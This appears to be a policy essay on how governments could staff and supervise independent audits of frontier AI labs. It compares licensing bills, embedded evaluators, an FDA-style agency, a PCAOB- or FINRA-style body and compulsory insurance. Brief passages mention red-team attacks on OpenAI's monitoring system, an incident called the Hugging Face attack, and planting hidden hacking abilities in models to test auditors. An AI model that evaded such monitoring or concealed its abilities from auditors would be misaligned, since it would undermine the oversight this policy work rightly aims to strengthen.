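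OpenAI says that the three researchers broke its rules on sensitive information. It also alleged "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described in their letter, and denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company declined to discuss the details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, but other employees may still conclude that talking to an evaluator is risky.

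OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations. On 9 October it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and promised to announce the details in the coming weeks. METR published its study of OpenAI's monitoring system on 22 October, so their work together had not stopped altogether. But the study involved three weeks of attacks on that system, which is much narrower than the continuing, employee-like access Altman had promised.

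### How much six people can cover

Apollo Research, which hopes to become an embedded evaluator itself, argues that outsiders need to be present throughout development. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose long before the model was ready for release, so a test of the finished version could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Someone inside can check that by asking the right colleague, which takes far less time than trying to infer it from outside.

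A well-placed team may need little labour to investigate a company. METR's study of Anthropic took two and a half people eleven weeks, which is about half a year of one person's work, or roughly $210,000 at the midpoint of METR's advertised salary range. Even with overheads, that is much less than the $1 million suggested for a level-two audit. At the same rate, six people could complete about eleven such investigations a year if they did nothing else.

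Access also reduced the computing power METR needed. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data, because the company had already run the benchmarks. But relying on a company's scores means trusting that it ran the tests properly. An auditor who wants to draw out a model's full hacking ability, or to repeat the company's tests, still needs a lot of computing power. Evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests, according to remarks by Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

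Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents while trying to design their own tests, and would leave other things unexamined. He is right if an audit has to cover the whole company. A team this size could answer one serious question well each month, but it could not rule out an undisclosed training run or an ignored warning. Ruling those out requires continuous monitoring, which Brundage and colleagues expect will need new technology as well as more people.

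Still, METR found six people for this work without matching lab pay. The case for matching it is stronger if every frontier developer needs a much larger team, or if evaluators can't move between companies.

### Bank examiners and the power to stay

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Regulators do this because a big bank understands its own risks better than any outsider, and examiners on site can notice dangerous behaviour early. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect.

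The biggest difference between METR and American bank examiners is legal power. Federal examiners can inspect all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Their agencies can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it or remove its managers. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything. It can object publicly if the company ignores its advice, which bank examiners usually can't do because their reports are confidential. Senior bank examiners generally have to wait a year before taking a job at a bank they have recently examined.

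Krell notes that banks also get larger teams, rotating staff and procedures developed over decades. Supervision can still fail, as it did in 2012, when traders in JPMorgan Chase's London office lost about $6 billion while dozens of federal examiners were working inside the bank. An AI laboratory is much smaller than JPMorgan, so it should need fewer examiners, but they will have the same difficulty knowing which part of the company to examine.

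Anthropic let METR in voluntarily and could presumably end the arrangement or decline to renew it, whereas a bank can't send its examiners away. Doing so would be embarrassing, especially while the company prepares to sell shares to the public, and METR could say publicly that it had left. But METR would lose access to new evidence just when outsiders most needed to know what had gone wrong. Managers could also limit access less noticeably, by answering questions slowly or discussing sensitive matters in meetings that evaluators don't attend. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier could report such obstruction to officials, and the company could face a fine of up to $1 million a day.

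## The experts government still needs to supervise verifiers

A government that delegates audits because it can't hire AI experts will still need some to supervise the verifiers. When a verifier complains that a developer is hiding evidence, officials have to work out whether the complaint is justified. Licensing is supposed to keep verifiers competent as well as independent, and it can do so only if officials can tell a good audit from a bad one.

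### What a licensing office has to do

The FRONTIER Act, the July bill in the U.S. House, would require the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to judge whether a verifier's methods work before licensing it. Suppose an applicant plans to measure a model's hacking ability with 50 short puzzles. An official would need enough experience to see that short puzzles are a poor test of whether the model can carry out a long attack. Kalkar and colleagues point out that an evaluator can properly apply a method that can't support the conclusion.

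The bill allows panels of outside experts to advise on granting and revoking licences. This would help, but the panels would have to recruit from the same small field as the verifiers and developers.

The office would also have to notice when a licensed verifier became too lenient. This is difficult because a lenient report on a dangerous company can look much like an honest report on a safe one. Officials would need to ask why a test stopped early, or why the verifier accepted an explanation without checking it, and people who have run such tests are much more likely to ask. Officials would also have to review large developers' reports of serious incidents and their summaries, normally sent every three months, of the risks from their internal use of models.

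An urgent referral would require different skills and a much faster response. If a verifier warned of an imminent catastrophe, the Commerce Secretary could provisionally suspend the model without a technical assessment. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The government would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order, probably over objections from some of the world's best AI researchers. It would need a written finding to make the order final and a new one, based on current facts, for each renewal. The developer could apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days.

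One provision requires officials to apply any methods the Secretary has published for assessing the risk in question before they make the finding needed for a final order. This could discourage the department from preparing, because a department short of experts would find it easier to publish no methods.

The table gives a rough estimate of the technical staff that the office supervising these audits might need. It assumes, as before, that 30 experts could audit five developers twice a year, so each report takes three years of one expert's time.

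| Task | Main skill | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Judging verifiers' methods | Designing tests and elicitation | 3 |
| Reading audit and incident reports | Machine learning, investigation | 3 |
| Responding to urgent referrals | Cybersecurity, biology, loss of control | 2 |
| Writing technical rules | Knowledge of how companies train models | 1 |
| Repeating one report in five | The same skills as the original audit | 6 |
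| Total | | 15 |

The six experts for repeat audits follow from the assumptions, but the other nine are a guess. If the office needs twice as many as guessed, the total rises from 15 to 24. The office would also need lawyers, accountants and security staff to investigate verifiers' funding and settle disputes over redactions, but government already employs many such people.

On these figures, supervision takes about half as many experts as direct auditing. The reduction is larger when there is more auditing to supervise. If three verifiers employed 90 experts between them, the office would need 27. If the verifiers had only 11 experts in total, supervising them would take about as many people as doing the audits.

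### Money and hiring powers in Washington

The FRONTIER Act gives the licensing office no funding and no special hiring authority. Unless Congress changed this, the office would have to recruit experts under the ordinary federal pay ceiling of $197,200 and pay them from the Commerce Department's existing budget. At that salary, 15 experts would cost about $3 million a year, nearly a third of CAISI's current budget.

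The June discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives was much more generous. It would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, although Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. Licensing verifiers was only one of the 27 duties this money would have covered, along with others such as labelling AI-generated content and studying weaknesses in the supply of computer chips. CAISI could also have charged verifiers and large developers fees to recover its costs, and spent the proceeds without annual approval from Congress.

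The draft would also have eased recruitment. It would have let the Commerce Secretary appoint technical experts outside the usual laws on appointments, job classification and pay, at salaries up to the vice president's official rate, about $292,000 in 2026. That maximum is about $95,000 above the ordinary ceiling and slightly more than the lowest salary in METR's August advertisement. NIST already has special authority to hire up to 15 technical experts, and the draft would have removed that limit. Fifteen people at the maximum salary would cost $4.4 million, less than a twentieth of the authorised money.

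These powers would not have replaced a recruit's lost shares or relaxed the conflict-of-interest rules. They would also have expired three years after enactment, along with the rest of the section establishing CAISI. An expert who joined a year after the law passed would have had only two years before the section expired, and some candidates would have hesitated to leave a secure job for that.

Even so, the draft did more to address the supervision problem than the July bill that followed. It required CAISI to tell Congress every year which skills it lacked and how it might recruit people who had them. The July bill requires yearly reports on the market for verifiers, but not on whether the licensing office is competent.

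Kalkar and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to protect the supervising body from political change, funding restrictions and government salary caps, and that this body could be a private organisation. A private supervisor could hire more easily. But somebody in government would have to judge whether the supervisor was competent, so government would still need to recruit people with the expertise to do that.

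### California's Government Operations Agency

California has given the job of supervising IVOs to its Government Operations Agency, which oversees the state's own administration, including the Department of Technology. The final text of the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to write the criteria for designating IVOs and the procedures for suspending them. The agency must consider whether an applicant's staff have enough technical expertise, so it needs someone who can judge how much is enough. The law includes no appropriation, fees or hiring powers for this work.

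It does require working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups are a cheap way for the agency to get knowledge it lacks, but they also let companies help write the criteria for the people who will audit them. The agency will need at least a few experts of its own to tell whether an engineer's objection to a test is technical or commercial.

Once the agency has designated an IVO, it will have little evidence about the quality of the IVO's audits. The yearly report that the law requires covers the IVO's methods, any relevant changes in its governance or funding, and changes to the information in its application, but it doesn't have to include audit findings. The agency's procedures must allow for suspending an IVO that misrepresents something in an audit report, but the law doesn't require anyone to send the agency those reports. The expert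 group's November proposal to give regulators the unredacted findings would correct this.

Legislators knew capacity was a problem. An earlier version of the bill created a seven-member commission, with only one seat reserved for an academic who researches AI safety. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes the state Chamber of Commerce's objection that no seven people could have the expertise to judge standards across so many industries. The Chamber wanted to weaken the bill, but the committee accepted this objection and suggested adding staff or using working groups. The final law dropped the commission and kept the working groups.

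Nobody seems to have firmly estimated what supervision will cost the state. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) listed the cost of designating verifiers under an earlier version of the bill only as "unknown, potentially significant". The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) gave the agency's estimate for the auditor register, $5 million to $10 million a year. That estimate was for an early version of the bill and included such things as a website, data management and complaint handling. A register that needs no frontier expertise could cost as much as CAISI's whole budget, and an office that has to run one may have little money left for experts.

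### Boeing and the 737 MAX

American aircraft certification is an example of a regulator delegating more than it can supervise. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees carry out checks on its behalf, partly because it could never hire enough engineers to do them all. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that taking the work back would require about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion.

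Boeing employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, but some FAA staff who needed to know this did not.

A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. The FAA office responsible for Boeing had a few dozen staff to oversee a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people. The panel recommended a review of whether the office had enough experienced engineers. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA did not fully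 understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

More experts would not have solved every problem. The House transportation committee's 2020 report described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists at Boeing's urging. It also found that Boeing had withheld the results of a simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS, a delay he considered catastrophic. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test but didn't tell the agency.

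One of the inquiries, by a committee the transportation secretary appointed, defended delegation itself in January 2020 as an effective part of the system. Congress also kept delegation, but in December 2020 it required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on the agency's behalf and authorised money to recruit more technical specialists.

An IVO's staff would not work for the developer, so they should be freer to report bad news than Boeing's employees were. But the FAA had decades of experience certifying aircraft and still lost track of one important system. A new AI licensing office would start with no such experience and would supervise checks on products that change much faster.

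### The PIP breast implants

European medical device regulation is closer to the IVO model. Manufacturers choose and pay private certifiers, which national authorities designate and supervise. One of these certifiers, the German company TÜV Rheinland, approved the quality system of the French implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) and audited it for more than a decade.

During that time, PIP was filling many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the auditors arrived. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, several hundred thousand women worldwide had received PIP implants.

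An unannounced visit to the storeroom might have caught PIP sooner, but better chemists at TÜV would not necessarily have done so. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that the law had not generally required certifiers to make surprise visits or test devices unless they had evidence that something was wrong. A French appeal court nevertheless found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent.

The EU's reform, a 2017 regulation that took effect in 2021, set requirements for the supervising authorities as well as the certifiers. Each authority must have enough competent staff permanently available. A team from the European Commission and other member states helps it assess each applicant, which makes it harder for one country to supervise laxly. The authority must visit each certifier at least once a year, watch some of its audits and re-check a sample of its assessments, particularly of clinical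 evidence. Every few years, it must reassess the certifier completely. Certifiers must inspect manufacturers without warning at least once every five years.

The new rules also caused a shortage of certifiers. When they took effect, only about 20 had been approved, compared with more than 50 under the old system. Manufacturers waited so long for certificates that the EU later extended its deadlines. An AI licensing office with high standards and too few staff could likewise take so long to approve verifiers that developers had nobody to hire. Joint assessment might reduce that risk if governments lent one another experts. UK AISI, for example, could send a few people to help judge an American verifier's tests.

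### When checking a sample is enough

Supporters of IVOs can reasonably reply that a supervisor doesn't have to repeat all the work. In financial auditing, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects only a selection of the audits it oversees. Its inspectors judged that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in 46 per cent of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. The board picks many audits because they look risky, so these figures overstate the problem across all audits, but they show that a sample can expose a lot of bad work.

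Reviewing a sample of reports works only if the reviewers are good at recognising unjustified approvals. The 47 per cent chance of catching a lenient verifier, given earlier, was calculated for officials who recognise half of the unjustified approvals they review. If they recognised only 10 per cent, the chance would fall to 11 per cent, which would not deter any of the three verifiers in the example. The less skilled officials would have to review every report to bring it back to 47 per cent. A small office therefore needs better experts than a large one, and government finds such experts the hardest to recruit.

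Officials could partly make up for limited skill by using tests with known answers. Kalkar and colleagues borrow this idea from forensic laboratories, where supervisors can slip simulated cases into ordinary work without telling the analysts. With the licensing office's agreement, an AI developer could plant a hidden hacking ability in one version of a model or a false entry in its test records. If the verifier missed it, the office could show that something had gone wrong without having to win a technical argument. The office would still need at least one expert to design a fair test, and the developer would have to keep the test secret from the verifier.

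Sampling also depends on access. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could demand a verifier's full report and supporting materials, which would let them check its reasoning. But the bill gives them no express right to run their own tests on the developer's models. To "reproduce or validate" a finding, they would order another assessment from a licensed verifier. In a market with three verifiers, the second would be judging a competitor whose client it might want to win or whose staff it might want to hire. Giving the government's own testers the right to repeat selected experiments would be much more reliable.

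Those testers would need regular practice. Kalkar and colleagues argue that the supervising body should not carry out evaluations itself, because this would create conflicts of interest. Their worry is reasonable, since an office that had missed a danger in its own tests might be slow to criticise a verifier for missing it too. But officials who only read other people's reports will soon fall behind in a field where a difficult test can become too easy within months. A workable compromise would be for CAISI to keep testing models and lend staff to the licensing office for re-checks, provided they did not review audits of models they had tested.

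Under these conditions, 15 good experts could plausibly supervise the verifiers of five developers. But sampling can't help with an urgent referral. If a verifier reported on a Friday evening that a model could break into power stations, the Secretary would need people that weekend who could understand the evidence and already knew the company's systems. Their managers would also have to be willing to act on what they said.

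## Other institutional forms for frontier audits

Licensing competing verifiers is only one way to get audits from people who earn more than civil servants. American law already provides for agencies funded by industry fees, nuclear laboratories run by contractors, a non-profit that oversees accountants and an industry body that regulates stockbrokers. Some critics of independent verification organisations (IVOs) would rather rely on insurers, who lose money when they misjudge a risk.

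### A public agency that charges fees

Under a 1992 law, a company that wants to sell a new drug in America pays the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a fee, whatever the agency decides. The fee is now more than $4 million for an application with clinical data, and such fees cover most of the cost of reviewing new drugs. Since 2016 the FDA has also been able to pay some scientists up to the president's salary of $400,000, slightly more than the midpoint of METR's salary range. The reviewers work for the government, and a company that dislikes them can't hire others.

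A similar agency for AI would cost developers little. Thirty experts at $400,000 each, plus computing, would cost about $12.6 million a year, or $2.5 million for each of five developers. The law could require developers to admit the agency's staff and run its queries free of charge, so the agency would need little hardware of its own.

Several politicians and executives want a federal AI agency. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei favours an "FAA for AI" that could block model releases from its first day. Representative Pramila Jayapal would require AI companies to obtain a charter, as national banks do. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a new National AI Charter Authority that would be funded by charter fees and manage federal testing. Her framework is not yet a bill and doesn't define "AI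 company".

A smaller change would let existing agencies pay more. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood propose that Congress let agencies hire up to 20 AI experts outside the usual hiring and pay rules, as the Pentagon already can. Twenty people would be two-thirds of the audit team costed earlier. The idea has some support on the right, since they wrote for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that former Trump officials founded.

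Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, accepts that Congress could in theory give an agency industry funding, its own pay scale and faster rule-making, but doubts that it would ever go far enough. He says that Congress creates industry bodies when it wants these things. He is probably right that it won't let civil servants earn $1 million a year, which he assumes is the salary needed to hire a good AI engineer. But the FDA and the banking regulators already combine industry fees with special pay, so Congress has precedents for much of what he thinks it would refuse.

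Fees give the industry some influence even when companies can't choose their examiner. Every five years, Congress has to renew the FDA's power to charge drug companies fees, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its review-time targets with the companies. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later, though the FDA disputed their analysis. AI companies release models much more often than drug companies release drugs, and would press at least as hard for fast reviews.

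Political control is a bigger worry. Thomas notes that after the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. Fees would give an AI agency a steadier income than CAISI has, but they wouldn't have kept Collin Burns from losing his job there.

### A laboratory run by a contractor

The scientists who design American nuclear weapons at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore work for contractors rather than the civil service. The Energy Department owns the laboratories and pays the contractors, which universities and companies formed together, to run them. Other departments sponsor research centres that non-profits such as RAND and MITRE operate. The legal term for all of these is "federally funded research and development center". An agency may sponsor one for long-term work that neither its own staff nor an ordinary contractor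 could do well.

Because the contractor employs the staff, the federal pay scale and hiring process don't apply to them. The contractor can also employ foreigners on unclassified work, which CAISI can't do. But the government limits how much of each salary it will reimburse. The limit for most contracts was $646,000 in 2024 and rises with wages. Agencies can make narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers whose skills they need, and a contractor can add its own money. A research centre could therefore pay more than the $503,000 at the top of METR's range, though it has no shares to offer and would need an exception to pay $1 million from public money.

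The national laboratories also have more computing power than any other civilian part of government. Livermore, Oak Ridge and Argonne run some of the fastest supercomputers in the world. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on a machine at Los Alamos. The model was meant to help the laboratory's scientists, not to be audited, but the agreement shows that a developer may let a model leave its own systems if the site is secure enough. An auditor working at such a site could examine a model's internals without the developer watching.

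The contract that sets up a research centre binds only the centre and its sponsor. An AI company wouldn't have to hand over a model unless it consented or a law gave the sponsor a right of access. Only officials could license a verifier or block a model, because federal rules don't let contractors exercise that sort of authority.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, argues in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that national laboratories should help test models for dangers to national security. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) propose in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* to pair an institution like RAND, which can do classified research, with a non-profit with expertise in civil and political rights, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology. Nguyen and Tabassi have held senior AI posts at the National Security Agency and NIST.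 All three think no public or private organisation has yet evaluated frontier models at scale, so they would choose testers for their commitment to the public interest as well as their capacity.

An existing centre could start work fairly soon. NIST, CAISI's parent, sponsors a cybersecurity centre that MITRE runs. Setting up that centre took about a year and a half, from the first public notice in 2013 to the contract in 2014, but giving it a new task would take less time.

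A research centre depends on its sponsor for money and assignments, so it is poorly protected from political pressure. A Commerce Secretary who disliked its findings could stop asking it to test models. Secrecy could also hide its work from the public. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body holding this much sensitive information could become a "bespoke, intelligence-community subsidiary". The national laboratories also have a conflict of interest, because they use the leading companies' models in their research and have signed partnerships with several of those companies.

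### A single non-profit board

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accountants who audit companies. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would be a non-profit that could strike off bad auditors, and the government would have to approve its standards. It would take over much of the work that the FRONTIER Act gives to the licensing office.

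Congress could also make a single non-profit responsible for the audits themselves. Fathom treats this as an open question. It wants verification to be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for lesser harms, and says a competitive market suits voluntary verification better than compulsory. This is a concession, since Hadfield and Clark relied on competition to improve verifiers.

Listed companies and stockbrokers fund the PCAOB through a compulsory fee, which Ho (2025), in *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*, puts at $306 million for 2026. Because thousands of companies contribute, one company paying late does little damage, whereas one late payer could do much more damage to a similar body funded by a few AI developers.

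The law that created the PCAOB in 2002 lets it pay salaries comparable to those in the private sector. Until 2025 its chair earned $672,676 a year and the other four members $546,891 each, more than twice what a cabinet secretary earns. Its 2026 budget set aside $272.9 million for personnel and planned for 817 staff by the end of the year, or about $334,000 each, including benefits. AI laboratories pay far more, but the PCAOB shows that Congress has been willing to let a body with public duties pay hundreds of people well.

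The board then lost part of this freedom without any change in the law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve its budget, and the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, had called the board's salaries too high as early as 2007. In December 2025 the board voted to cut its chair's pay by 52 per cent and the other members' by 42 per cent, to roughly $323,000 and $317,000. CFO Dive (2026) quotes Atkins saying the cuts fitted the "ethos of public service". Some of the best-paid staff also took cuts, though most didn't. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025) reports that the board had already survived an attempt in Congress to abolish it. Umesh's *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (2026) reports that its budget falls again in 2027, to $350 million.

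An AI board that paid its engineers $1 million each would be a much easier target for such cuts. Moving experts off the government payroll protects their salaries only while the officials who approve the budget think the money is well spent.

The PCAOB annually inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. Its inspectors pick particular audits, read the working papers and question the people who did the work. Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* reports that the current chair, Jim Logothetis, wants inspectors to look less at individual files and more at each firm's system for controlling quality. An AI board should be slow to copy this shift, because evaluators are still working out how to measure a model's hacking ability, whereas accountants broadly agree on how to check a company's cash. A verifier could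 follow its own procedures perfectly while running tests that are too easy.

The SEC appoints the PCAOB's members, and until 2010 could remove them only for good cause, such as wilful abuse of authority. The Supreme Court assumed that the president, too, could remove SEC commissioners only for good cause. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* it ruled by five votes to four that this double protection was unconstitutional, because it left the president unable to hold the board to account. The law describes the board as a private corporation, but the court treated it as part of the government for this purpose. The court let the board continue but allowed the SEC to dismiss its members at will.

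Since *Slaughter*, the president has also been able to replace the SEC's commissioners, and through them the PCAOB's board. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* reports that the SEC has appointed Logothetis and three other new members, and that a change of administration has led to such changes before. An AI board modelled on the PCAOB would have more freedom over pay than an agency but hardly more protection from the White House. If it were the only body auditing frontier developers, a change of leadership could weaken every audit at once.

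The PCAOB's powers to discipline auditors also remain under challenge, although a district court ruled for the board on 30 September 2026 in a case brought by two anonymous auditors (Plotnick, 2026, *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win*). Lawyers would probably use similar arguments against an AI board that tried to punish a verifier.

### An industry body like FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is further from government than the PCAOB. It is a private body that almost every American stockbroking firm has to join. It writes rules, examines its members and can fine or expel them, all under the SEC's supervision. It is funded by members' fees, and the SEC doesn't set its salaries. Its chief executive has earned more than $2 million a year.

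In July 2026, Hassabis proposed an AI standards body modelled on FINRA. He expects industry to provide most of its funding so that it can attract leading researchers and afford large-scale tests. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he wanted the body running by the end of the year.

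The idea quickly won powerful supporters. According to Thomas, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped draft a version that would report to the SEC. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists Senator Dave McCormick among those attracted to the idea. But Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that it was unclear how the administration would fund the body or what the body would test.

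Thomas, who had proposed such a body in April, specifies many of these details. Any company with a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations would have to join, though foreign companies would have to obey the rules without a vote. The body's own staff would examine how developers select data, train models and monitor them after release. Even models for internal use would have to pass safety tests. Engineers would earn about $1 million a year, and developers would lend people to the committees that draft the rules.

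He would fund this by charging the companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. The law would set a minimum and a maximum rate. This is a good solution to the problem of relying on only four or five payers, because everyone who uses AI on American machines would contribute and no single developer could cut off the body's funding. But some of the biggest providers of computing power, including Google, also develop frontier models, so part of the conflict of interest would remain.

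Critics mostly fear that the companies would control their own regulator. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to the banks' payments to rating agencies before 2008. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that the public governors' interests can change over time. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, argues that self-regulatory bodies can play only a narrow role and can't replace public oversight.

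Thomas also wants a majority of the governors to be independent, and he would let the supervising agency write a rule itself if the industry body failed to. He expects developers to support enforcement because each will want its rivals examined. That seems plausible for a rule that burdens one company more than the others, but rivalry is less likely to help with a rule that would slow all of them down.

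Developers that agree among themselves to delay new products may also look like a cartel. *Governing AI Without Agencies* identifies antitrust law as the main legal limit on self-regulation in AI. Thomas proposes that Congress grant an exemption for cooperation on safety.

The Constitution also limits how much regulatory power the government can give private bodies. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set hours and wages for their competitors. Courts have since allowed private bodies to help regulate an industry as long as a government agency stays in charge, a requirement called the private nondelegation doctrine. Courts still disagree about how much control the agency needs.

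Horse racing has provided the main recent test. In 2020 Congress created a private authority for the sport, supervised by the Federal Trade Commission. An appeals court ruled in 2022 that this was unconstitutional because the commission couldn't change the authority's rules, and Congress then gave the commission that power. Judges have since disagreed about whether the authority may investigate and punish people. In 2024 an appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case.

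If an AI body decided that a developer's new model was too dangerous to release, the decision could damage the company as much as expulsion damages a stockbroker, so a court might require the government to review the decision before it took effect. Officials would then need to understand the tests well enough to confirm or reject the result, perhaps within days. Thomas accepts that an agency would have to approve every rule and hear appeals. He suggests building this agency out of CAISI, which would still have to recruit under the federal pay ceiling unless Congress changed it.

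The SEC's history suggests that the supervisor's job would grow. In 1975, after gaps appeared in the work of self-regulatory bodies, Congress expanded the SEC's control over them, giving the agency more power to change their rules and to enforce federal law directly (Cato Institute, 2026). If AI oversight followed the same course, the government would need more experts of its own each time the industry body fell short.

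Under the PCAOB and horse-racing cases, the president must be able to control an AI regulator if officials appoint its board and it exercises public power, while a government agency must be able to overrule it if it is private enough to choose its own leaders. Thomas relies on a private board whose members only the board can remove. This would protect the staff from sudden dismissals, but the agency above them would still change with each administration.

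### Compulsory liability insurance

In an essay for AI Frontiers, Gabriel Weil, a law professor and a fellow of the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), proposes an alternative to IVOs. Frontier developers would have to buy insurance against the harm their models cause to other people, and the insurers would do the checking, since they would have to pay for the harm they had insured.

Weil argues that an insurer has better incentives to judge a developer accurately. It loses money on claims if it judges the developer too leniently and charges too little, and it loses the customer if it judges too harshly. It also has a reason to keep monitoring the developer after signing the policy, because it may have to pay claims. It could refuse to renew unless the developer fixed a weak safeguard.

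Weil points to the history of Underwriters Laboratories, which now certifies billions of products. Fire insurers backed its creation in 1894 because they needed honest advice about the new danger of electricity. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but Weil thinks this works because the people a faulty product would hurt are usually the manufacturer's own customers, which is often not true of AI.

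His plan would also avoid the government's recruitment problem, at least for ordinary accidents. Insurers could hire the same specialists as an IVO at any salary, or pay an evaluator to do the work. Their contracts would require developers to give them access to models, and a developer that refused would have no policy and couldn't legally operate. Officials would only set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, which they already do for other kinds of insurance.

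When losses are very large, the insurer's interests no longer match the public's. Suppose the law requires $5 billion of cover, and each year a developer's models have a 2 per cent chance of causing a $500 million accident and a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe.

| | Average yearly cost to society | Average yearly cost to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million accident | $10 million | $10 million |
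| $1 trillion catastrophe | $1 billion | $5 million |

The insurer bears the full cost of the accident but only 0.5 per cent of the cost of the catastrophe, because its liability stops at $5 billion. A safeguard that cost $20 million a year and halved the chance of catastrophe would save society an average of $500 million a year but the insurer only $2.5 million, so the insurer would have little reason to demand it.

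Weil accepts that where losses are too large for an insurer to pay, the insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, and would keep public oversight of the risks that the premium doesn't cover. He also argues that many precautions against ordinary accidents, such as containing models properly during tests, reduce the risk of catastrophe too. This is probably true of the failures behind the Hugging Face attack. But frontier audits exist largely to deal with catastrophes, and under Weil's proposal the government would still need experts to oversee those risks.

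Insurers may not want the business. Tech Policy Press relays a report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers can't see which models their customers use, how customers control those models or whether promised safeguards exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and it never developed a good way to check this kind of information.

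Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches before they had a record of satellite losses, and nuclear reactors that had never melted down. The nuclear case only partly supports him. In 1957 private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, so the Price-Anderson Act added a government promise of $500 million. Each plant now buys $500 million of private cover, and if an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute to a shared pool of about $16 billion.

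He suggests a similar pool for AI developers, but there are far fewer of them than there are American reactors, which number more than 90. If each of five developers had to contribute $10 billion after a catastrophe, the pool would reach $50 billion, or 5 per cent of the loss in the example. The government could promise to cover some of the rest, as it does for terrorist attacks. That would help victims, but taxpayers would bear a risk that the developers created.

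Other schemes try to put a price on the largest risks directly. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory fee for each large training run, which would rise with the computing power used. Computing power is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger, so a careful developer might pay as much as a careless one. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn a regular return but lose their money if a defined disaster happens. Investors put up the money in advance, so it would be paid out even if the developer went bankrupt. But investors would have to judge the chance of a disaster, and would probably rely on the same few evaluators as everyone else.

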